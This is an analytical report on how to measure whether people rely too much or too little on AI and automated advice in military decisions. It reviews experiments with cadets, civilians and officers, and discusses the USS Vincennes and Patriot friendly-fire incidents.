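These measures have several weaknesses. They leave out the six tracks that both got wrong, although shared errors are the hardest to notice. They count a false engagement the same as a miss unless testers score hostile and harmless tracks separately. They also require the person to give an answer before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. A Maven analyst who opens an image with the yellow box already on it has no first answer to record. Having to commit to a first answer may also make people more reluctant to switch.

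A more accurate aid makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less evidence about how operators handle them. The score of 0.40 comes from ten cases, so the operator's true rate could plausibly be from about 17 to 69 per cent. Experimenters often address this by showing more errors than the system would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues gave 200 people 16 hotel reviews each to classify as genuine or fake. Their AI was right about 86 per cent of the time, but they chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. This produces enough wrong advice to score, but people might switch to the AI's answer more often if they saw it succeed at its normal rate.

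### Relying by the wrong amount or in the wrong cases

The example operator rejected right advice six times and accepted wrong advice six times. These counts do not show whether the operator should rely on the aid more or less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) answers that question by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who uses the same information as well as possible.

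Suppose radar returns are either clear or cluttered, and the operator can see which. In the 40 disagreements, the aid is right on 26 of the 28 clear tracks but on only 4 of the 12 cluttered ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the aid on clear tracks and rejects it on cluttered ones, which gives 26 + 8 = 34 right answers. The ideal decision-maker therefore follows the aid in 28 of 40 cases, or 70 per cent. The operator followed it in 75 per cent, and so over-relies on it by this definition.

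Guo and colleagues measure the loss from relying on the aid the wrong amount by giving the ideal decision-maker the operator's switching rate. It now has to follow the aid 30 times, so it does so on all 28 clear tracks and on two cluttered ones. The expected number of right answers falls only from 34 to about 33.3, a loss of about 0.7. The operator actually got 28 right, and the remaining loss of about 5.3 answers comes from following the aid in the wrong cases.

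Guo and colleagues call these costs reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most that combining the person and the AI could gain over the better of the two alone:

reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

R is the ideal score (34), Rm is the ideal score at the operator's own switching rate (33.3), B is the operator's score (28), and R0 is the score from always using the better single source (30). The operator's reliance loss is about 0.17 and the discrimination loss is about 1.33. Teaching this operator to notice clutter could therefore recover most of the lost answers, while telling them to trust the aid a little less would do almost nothing.

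Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an online experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suggested that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. The calculation assumes that the ideal decision-maker can learn the right response to each case from the experiment's own data, which exaggerates what a person could achieve. Guo and colleagues repeated it with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

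### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the same two problems without an ideal decision-maker. The hit rate H is the share of right advice that a person follows after disagreeing at first. The false alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice they follow. When there are only two possible answers, H equals relative AI reliance and F equals one minus relative self-reliance. Two formulas turn these rates into sensitivity (d′) and bias (c):

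d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Sensitivity is zero if a person follows right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. Bias is negative if they tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it.

The example operator has H = 0.80 and F = 0.60, which gives a sensitivity of 0.59 and a bias of −0.55. This operator tends to accept advice but is poor at telling good advice from bad. At that sensitivity, the operator would do best by following the aid almost every time, which would get about 30 of the 40 answers right. To do noticeably better than the aid, the operator has to become more sensitive.

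People in experiments often have the opposite bias. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and rejected it 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a bias of about +0.63. These people were about as bad as the invented operator at telling good advice from bad, but they rejected far more advice overall, even though the AI was right in about 62 per cent of the disagreements.

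The same method can measure how well someone finds errors in AI-drafted text. A hit is then an error that the reviewer corrects, and a false alarm is a true statement that the reviewer changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold for making a change:

β* = (share of true statements / share of errors) × (value of leaving a true statement alone + cost of changing it) / (value of correcting an error + cost of missing it)

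Suppose 5 per cent of the statements in an intelligence summary are wrong, missing an error is nine times as bad as changing a true statement, and correct decisions add no value. True statements then outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so the officer should change a statement when the evidence is at least 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely if the statement is wrong as if it is true. If only 0.5 per cent are wrong, this threshold rises to about 22, so an officer may change fewer statements in a more accurate summary without being complacent.

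In a short test, an operator may reject all ten pieces of wrong advice, which makes F zero and z(F) infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one to the total, so F becomes 0.5/11, or about 5 per cent. The result still depends heavily on a few cases, so testers need many more cases before they can rank individual operators.

### Checking behaviour and eye tracking

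None of these scores shows how someone reached a decision. An analyst may accept a correct label after studying the image or without looking at it. Software logs can distinguish these cases by recording whether the analyst opened the original image, how long they spent on it and whether they consulted another source. But logs can't show that the analyst understood the image or that the check was worth the delay.

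Measuring how often people check the system's output is especially useful when the system is a language model. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that agreement and switching rates assume a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong. A staff officer may instead question a model over twenty turns, keep its account of the terrain, reject its forecast and adopt its framing of the problem without noticing. The paper suggests measuring how much of the model's text survives in the final document, how the model's influence grows from turn to turn, and how often people open its sources. Surviving text is ambiguous evidence, because an officer who checked every line and found no mistakes would also leave it unchanged. Planting known errors in the text helps distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

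An eye tracker records where people look, in what order and for how long. It can show that a radar operator never looked at a faint track, which a log of mouse clicks would miss. But it can't show why someone looked, so a long look at a confidence score may mean suspicion, confusion or interest. Other bodily signals are even harder to interpret. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) cite an earlier review by their laboratory, which found that the physiological measures suitable for aviation medicine all reflected arousal. They regard arousal as a sign of stress rather than a direct measure of trust.

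### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Ranes and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested whether trust questionnaires predict what military aviators do. Their 17 participants were active-duty Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes in a simulation with four simultaneous tasks. Participants turn off warning lights, follow radio instructions, keep a drifting circle inside a square and pump fuel between tanks (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024, *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*).

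The aviators could hand any task to automation at any time, or in response to a prompt that their performance had dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two. At the start, the aviators answered a six-item questionnaire about their general trust in technology, and after every trial they completed Jian and colleagues' scale.

Aviators who scored higher on general trust also reported more trust in this automation, but neither score predicted how long they used it (p > 0.48 for both), whether they turned it on unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt. The task mattered much more, with aviators turning on automation unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for the fuel task but in only 24 for the warning lights. They were more likely to follow prompts when they reported a heavier workload. Using the automation for an extra 10 per cent of the time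 was associated with a task score about one point higher, but not with a lower reported workload.

The aviators also used the 70 per cent and 90 per cent reliable automation about equally. This may have been sensible, even though it looks like poor calibration, because someone struggling with four tasks may gain from handing one to automation that is right only 70 per cent of the time. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough.

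The study is too small to show that trust and use are unrelated. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. A study of 17 people would miss a relationship of that size more often than not. The aviators also filled in Jian and colleagues' scale after using the automation, so their answers may partly reflect how the trial had gone. This automation carried out tasks rather than giving advice, so the West Point experiment in the next section is closer to decision support.

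Larger civilian studies suggest that stated trust weakly predicts behaviour. A correlation of 0.425 between stated reliance and how often people followed the advice means that stated reliance accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that roughly 40 per cent of participants reversed a decision after talking to an AI. It measured several kinds of trust, but only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was small.

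Stated trust and behaviour can move in different directions. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations switched to correct advice in 39 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with 30 per cent for those who saw none. The two groups' average trust scores were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, finds that people who report less trust after an error do not consistently rely on the system less.

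A commander can't find out from a survey alone whether a unit relies too much on a targeting system. The unit needs to work through realistic cases with known answers, including some in which the system gives wrong advice. Questionnaires can then help explain the results.

In 2023 the US Department of Defense's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Its purpose is to develop methods for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy and whether the people who use them trust them to the right degree. In 2025 the Center published a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons.

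### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers apply trust calibration to many decisions it does not suit. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches, and an AI tool recommends the left path because, correctly, it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust in the tool was well calibrated, but the important question was whether to take the shortest path at all. Waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced might have been better.

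Benk and Sokol base their argument on a distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, even if their probabilities are not. In a large-world problem, people may not know all the options or outcomes, or even what they want. They say calibration requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, a stable standard and a fixed set of options. A large-world problem may have none of these, and the AI may change what its user wants.

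The argument applies well to military planning. A staff could correctly judge that a system is good at finding the fastest route to a town and never ask whether to attack the town. That staff would score well on every measure in this section. Benk and Sokol also anticipate the reply that better mathematics would solve the problem. They argue that Guo and colleagues' method works only once someone has settled the options and the value of each outcome.

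Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for small-world problems, and many military uses of AI involve such problems. For example, whether a vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher does not depend on the commander's wider aims. Calibration also matters in large-world decisions, because a staff that asks the right question can still fail if it accepts a wrong answer about whether a bridge will carry its tanks.

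Their alternative is also harder to measure. They would judge a decision by how well its structure reflected the decision-maker's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate, but they admit that people tend to judge decisions by their results. Umpires in a wargame could record which options a staff considered before and after consulting the system, and whether anyone questioned the objective. The umpires would also need to measure reliance, because a staff can consider many options and still believe a false report.

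## Do military personnel trust AI advice too much or too little?

Experiments on this question seem to conflict. West Point cadets seldom followed wrong advice from an AI, and Australian cadets made much the same decisions with AI labels as without them. Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human analyst. Yet civilians in a simulated drone mission usually changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, although its advice was random. Part of the conflict arises because the experiments used different tasks and defined too much and too little trust differently.

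### How often people follow wrong advice

The most direct evidence comes from an aircraft identification task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from its wings, wing tips and tail whether it is friendly or hostile. They do five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. The first five test rounds allow 10 seconds and obscure part of the picture, while the last five allow 7 seconds and hide one feature completely.

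In most rounds, participants then get a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and can change their answer. They read that this adviser either has had extensive testing and training or is still going through them. The recommendation is randomly right or wrong, so it is wrong about half the time under either description.

About 9,000 adults in nine countries did this task in 2022. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army educates future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

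In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

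The difference may reflect skill at identifying aircraft rather than military training. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is close to chance. People who can hardly tell the aircraft apart have good reason to accept advice from an AI that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The full nine-country survey fits this explanation. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

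The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, and the groups differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and answered three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. The researchers invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered.

The experiment tested only commission errors. Cadets could not revise their answer when no recommendation arrived, so the experiment can't show whether they would miss a hostile aircraft because the AI had failed to flag it.

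### What the "aversion" rate counts

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Judging by the trial counts, these figures seem to include many people who rejected no advice.

The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easy trials should have included AI advice. The published total of 516 is close to that, so it seems to cover all of these trials, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

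The paper defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI recommended the same one would apparently count as averse. The paper's 229 cases of aversion may therefore include cadets who agreed with the AI. About half of the 516, or 258, would have had correct advice, so if all 229 cases were real rejections, cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations.

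If cadets were as accurate as they were in practice, about 199 of those 258 first answers were already right and only about 59 were wrong. Real aversion could therefore have occurred in at most about 11 per cent of all 516 trials. The reported rates for cadets and civilians are nearly equal because half of the advice was correct in both groups and most people kept their first answer. Any group that rarely changed its answers would score just under 50 per cent, whatever its members thought of AI.

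This problem does not affect the rate of following wrong advice, because a person can only switch to a wrong answer from a right one. The cadets' low rate of commission errors is therefore still valid, but the experiment does not give a good estimate of how often they rejected advice that would have helped.

### When people cannot check the evidence

People relied on AI far more in a study with a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 civilians through a simulated drone mission of 12 rounds. In each round, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

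A humanoid robot, which had told participants that it could process images but might make mistakes, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

Participants' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. These figures imply that they reversed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. The robot had the same influence whether it stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

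In signal detection terms, the participants had a sensitivity of about 0.5, which means they were about as bad at telling good advice from bad as the civilians in the datasets of Berger, Analytis and colleagues. Their bias of about −0.33 means they tended to accept advice, while those civilians tended to reject it.

Counting only cases in which the AI contradicted a right answer puts the West Point figures on the same basis. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up about 10 per cent of those right answers, and the matched civilians about 35 per cent. Both rates are still well below 53 per cent, but the gap between the two experiments is smaller than the gap between the published figures of 3.9 and 58 per cent.

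Participants in the drone mission had some reason to defer to the robot. Those who reversed an answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Someone with a faint memory might sensibly listen to a partner that claims to analyse images. But participants had no evidence that the robot was good at the task, and those who thought it more intelligent reversed their answers more often.

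### When people can see for themselves

AI had no detectable influence on cadets in an experiment where they could see the target throughout. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each.

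In each clip, a stranger approached or passed the team while carrying a gun or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. Trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders required them to positively identify hostile intent first. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels in the style of Athena AI, a commercial system. Some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed the chance of a correct decision.

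Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes, perhaps partly because the instructions warned them that labels could be wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the same experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations where people feel confident about what they see.

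That confidence was sometimes misplaced. If the published model is an ordinary logistic regression, its estimates imply that in the sharper clips of one scenario, trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera, meaning they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but there is no sign that they did. In the other scenario, trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time, so there was little room for labels to help.

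The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The trainees made 972 decisions, which the researchers divided among four models. For the sharper rifle-and-camera clips, the estimated effect of a correct label is zero, but within the margin of error, a correct label could have lowered the share of right decisions from 70 per cent to as little as 61 or raised it to as much as 78.

### Does knowing about AI help?

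Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learn more about it. In their theory, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate both the technology and their own understanding, and people who know a lot give it roughly the weight it deserves. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know a little about a subject are often overconfident.

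Researchers scored each participant's background in AI from two quiz questions, exposure to AI in the news and conversation, and experience with programming and AI products. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among those with more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the highest scores.

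The curve has the predicted shape, but half of the advice was right, so switching more meant accepting more good advice as well as more bad. The curve therefore does not show that a switching rate of 25 per cent was too high or that 16 per cent was about right.

Another comparison by Horowitz and Kahn does take accuracy into account, by counting only switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done poorly when practising, about 50 per cent of these switches were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. Knowing about AI may therefore help people who are weak at the task choose which advice to take.

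The expert end of the curve is based on few participants. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly. The model also explains very little of the variation in who switched and when.

The West Point cadets provide a partial test of the theory, because they knew more about AI than the matched civilians. About 14 per cent of the cadets answered both quiz questions correctly, and their average background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the civilians. They were also more doubtful about AI's accuracy. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

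But in Kahn and colleagues' model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The model tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one. After the model adjusted for background in AI, the cadets were still less likely than the civilians to follow wrong advice, so something else probably explains much of the difference.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the AI adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. A commander would want officers to respond to test results like this, but in the experiment the cadets had only the description, and the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. In the nine-country survey, these descriptions mattered mainly to people who already trusted AI more than average.

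### Do they trust a machine less than a person?

Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler's *Black Box Warfare*, published online by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, tested whether military personnel distrust advice because it comes from a machine. Its two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, recreated the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting and compared its advice with similar advice from a person. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence" of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

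An essay by Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. In the project description, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers treated it as an open question whether personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limits and doubts about who is accountable.

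This comparison can show which source people prefer, but not which of their decisions were correct. Suppose that 30 of 100 proposed strikes are unlawful, and that officers approve 85 of the 100 when a human analyst recommends them but 75 when an AI does. The officers would show algorithm aversion, yet they would still approve at least five unlawful strikes on the AI's advice. Their extra caution towards the AI would be a mistake unless its information was worse than the analyst's.

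Shereshevsky writes that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. Here, that means people did not favour the AI over the human source. It does not show that they weighed the evidence carefully before approving a strike. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

Participants in these experiments decided whether to approve a strike. People who are reluctant to kill on an AI's advice may still accept its advice to hold fire. The drone mission gives some support for this idea, because participants were less willing to abandon a judgement that the target was civilian than a judgement that it was an enemy.

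West Point cadets switched their answers almost equally often when advised by the AI and by the human analyst. Members of the public in nine countries followed a fully trained human analyst more often than a fully tested AI, but they followed an unfinished AI more often than a half-trained analyst.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, also found that people responded similarly to robot and human assistants, in this case after working with them for much longer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command simulation with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant. They then faced a moral dilemma about an imaginary war, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

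The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant, 20 changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect the civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

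The dilemma has no agreed answer, so these changes show that the advice influenced cadets, but not that they trusted it too much. Only 21 cadets were in the human group, so the experiment could easily have missed a 20-percentage-point difference between the robot and human groups. It also had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice simply because the researchers asked again.

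### What senior officers say they would trust

Cadets have little experience of command. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose students the military will draw its generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which notes that they do not represent the US military as a whole.

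Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, such as the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and civilian death toll. This method, a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the rating.

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, reducing trust to 0.47 at the highest toll. Officers also trusted the technology more when it was internationally regulated, but adoption by China or Russia made no clear difference.

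The officers' trust was clearly conditional, but the survey does not show how they would treat a particular AI recommendation. A low rating for a technology that kills many civilians may reflect disapproval of those deaths more than doubt that the technology works. Lushenko interprets the ratings as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the survey described technology that army forces use in battle, including for strikes. An officer might distrust an autonomous weapon and still rely heavily on software that summarises intelligence.

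Lushenko later gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. This is somewhat at odds with the caution of the West Point cadets, although stated trust predicts behaviour only weakly.

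### Why the results differ

The experiments that recorded decisions differ in what participants could check and in what the researchers compared.

| Experiment | What participants could check | What the researchers compared | Was one answer correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | A partly obscured picture | Right and wrong advice, cadets and civilians | Yes | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong AI advice, civilians 18% |
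| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory of a brief image | A robot that agreed or disagreed | Yes | 58% of answers reversed after disagreement |
| Dobos and colleagues | Video of the person | Right labels, wrong labels and no labels | Yes | No detectable effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Information about a proposed strike | AI and human sources | Not in this comparison | Less willingness to approve strikes on AI advice |
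| Tossell and colleagues | A written dilemma | Robot and human assistants | No | About half changed their choice for either |

Much of the difference probably depends on whether people could see the evidence. Australian trainees watched the stranger on video, and the labels had no measurable effect on their judgments. Participants in the drone mission had only a fading memory of the evidence and usually deferred to the robot. The aircraft task falls between the two, and people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in its harder rounds. If this pattern holds in real operations, an analyst with a clear image of a vehicle may rely too little on a correct label, while a commander who sees only a ranked list may rely on it too much.

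The Israeli result fits this pattern less neatly, because participants with less information were more reluctant to act on the AI's advice. The results may differ because an officer who cannot verify a proposed strike can refuse it, while participants in the drone mission had to classify the target as enemy or civilian even when they had no idea which it was.

High stakes do not reliably make people reject AI advice. Israeli personnel were most averse to the AI when many civilians were at risk, and senior American officers trusted AI less when it killed more civilians. But participants in the drone mission were reminded that mistakes could kill children, and they still gave up more than half of their correct answers when the robot disagreed. High stakes may make people more cautious when they have some basis for their own judgement, but more eager for help when they don't.

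None of the experiments isolates time pressure. The harder rounds of the aircraft task allowed less time and also hid part of the aircraft, so either change could have caused the extra switching. The drone mission showed its images briefly but let participants think for as long as they liked. No participant worked through a long queue of targets at the speed that disputed press reports describe in Gaza.

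The number of proposed targets also matters, because officers can be reluctant to approve each strike without reducing the total. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If officers approved 90 per cent of the team's targets and only 60 per cent of the AI's, they would approve as many of the AI's targets in three days as of the team's in a year.

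In all the experiments, mistakes had no real consequences. Real responsibility could make people rely on AI more or less. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people shift some of the blame for a terrible outcome onto a machine and so defer to it more. An officer who expects punishment for trusting a faulty machine has an incentive to defer less. The West Point cadets, who took part for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course points, had little reason to feel either pressure.

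The experiments also gave participants little opportunity to become complacent. The West Point cadets did ten rounds with an unfamiliar adviser that was right only half the time. Only Tossell and colleagues let people work with an adviser for months, and they then tested those people on a question with no correct answer. None of the experiments tested anyone like an analyst who has just approved several hundred correct labels in a row and has little reason to keep checking.

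## What part did misplaced trust play in real military errors?

Misplaced trust in a machine contributed to several well-known military errors, but it does not fully explain any of them. Crews and analysts also misread displays, worked with broken equipment or outdated records, and had too little time or too few people to check. Three of the six cases below, from 1988, 2003 and 2024, involve conventional automation, meaning radar and weapon-control software that follows rules written by engineers. Official inquiries examined all three. The other three involve AI, and most public information about them comes from journalists and unnamed officials.

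A bad outcome does not prove overtrust. The diagnosis depends on what the system showed and what its users knew about it.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people aboard.

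The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. The ship's data tapes, which were available to Rear Admiral William Fogarty when he led the Navy's investigation in 1988, showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew reported a military code, and shortly before the launch a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending.

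Fogarty attributed the military code to a mistake in using the equipment. To read an aircraft's code, an operator places a marker over the aircraft on the screen. The operator had apparently left the marker near the airport while the airliner flew on, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the false report of a descent. Once people in the control room had heard "F-14", they interpreted later information to fit that identification.

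Later analysts have proposed another explanation for the descent. The ship's network had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a distant naval aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read out accurate data for the naval aircraft, not the airliner.

The displays made either mistake easier to make and harder to notice. The large screens in front of the captain showed where an aircraft was but not its altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, someone had to read successive figures off a small separate display and compare them. One officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, but the captain had only minutes to decide while also directing a gun battle.

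Kahn and colleagues call this case a rejection of correct output, which describes the result better than it describes what the crew believed. Fogarty's account describes no one who saw a climbing airliner on the screen and decided that Aegis was wrong. The captain relied on spoken reports that misrepresented the data, and he thought the system and his crew agreed. A general instruction to trust Aegis more would not have helped him, because he believed he was already following it. A symbol on the main screen showing whether each aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped.

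### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

In the Tornado's case, the Patriot software misidentified the aircraft and the Patriot crew accepted the classification. According to the British Ministry of Defence inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, the software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, partly because its criteria for that class were very broad. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived from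 the United States, so the crew could not easily check what they saw against other units' information.

The inquiry found that the crew had completed their training, but that the training focused on recognising generic threats and did little to prepare them for false alarms. It also found that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because its flight path was about to change and the software would then have reclassified it.

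The F/A-18 case has less to do with a person accepting advice. The system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. If that is right, the officer misunderstood what the battery would do next, and nobody judged whether the system's classification was correct.

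The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report it summarised publicly in 2005. It found that Patriot had done well against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but that identification equipment had performed poorly, batteries lacked a shared picture of the air, and the system's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. The Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, when a crew would have no time to examine each track. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every ballistic missile Patriot engaged.

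With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose the software recognised every missile and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would correctly identify nine missiles and misclassify about four aircraft, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. There were more opportunities for error than this invented example allows, because many batteries could see the same aircraft on one flight. The Board likewise observed that there were millions of encounters, so even very unlikely failures could cause deaths.

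John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the crews' part in these failures for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he attributes it to two decisions the Army made long before the war. Engineers had automated the tasks they could and left the rest to people, without working out whether people could do them. The Army then assumed that an automated system needed less expertise and trained crews largely through routine drills. Tests had shown for years that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but crews did not learn enough about this to recognise it when it happened.

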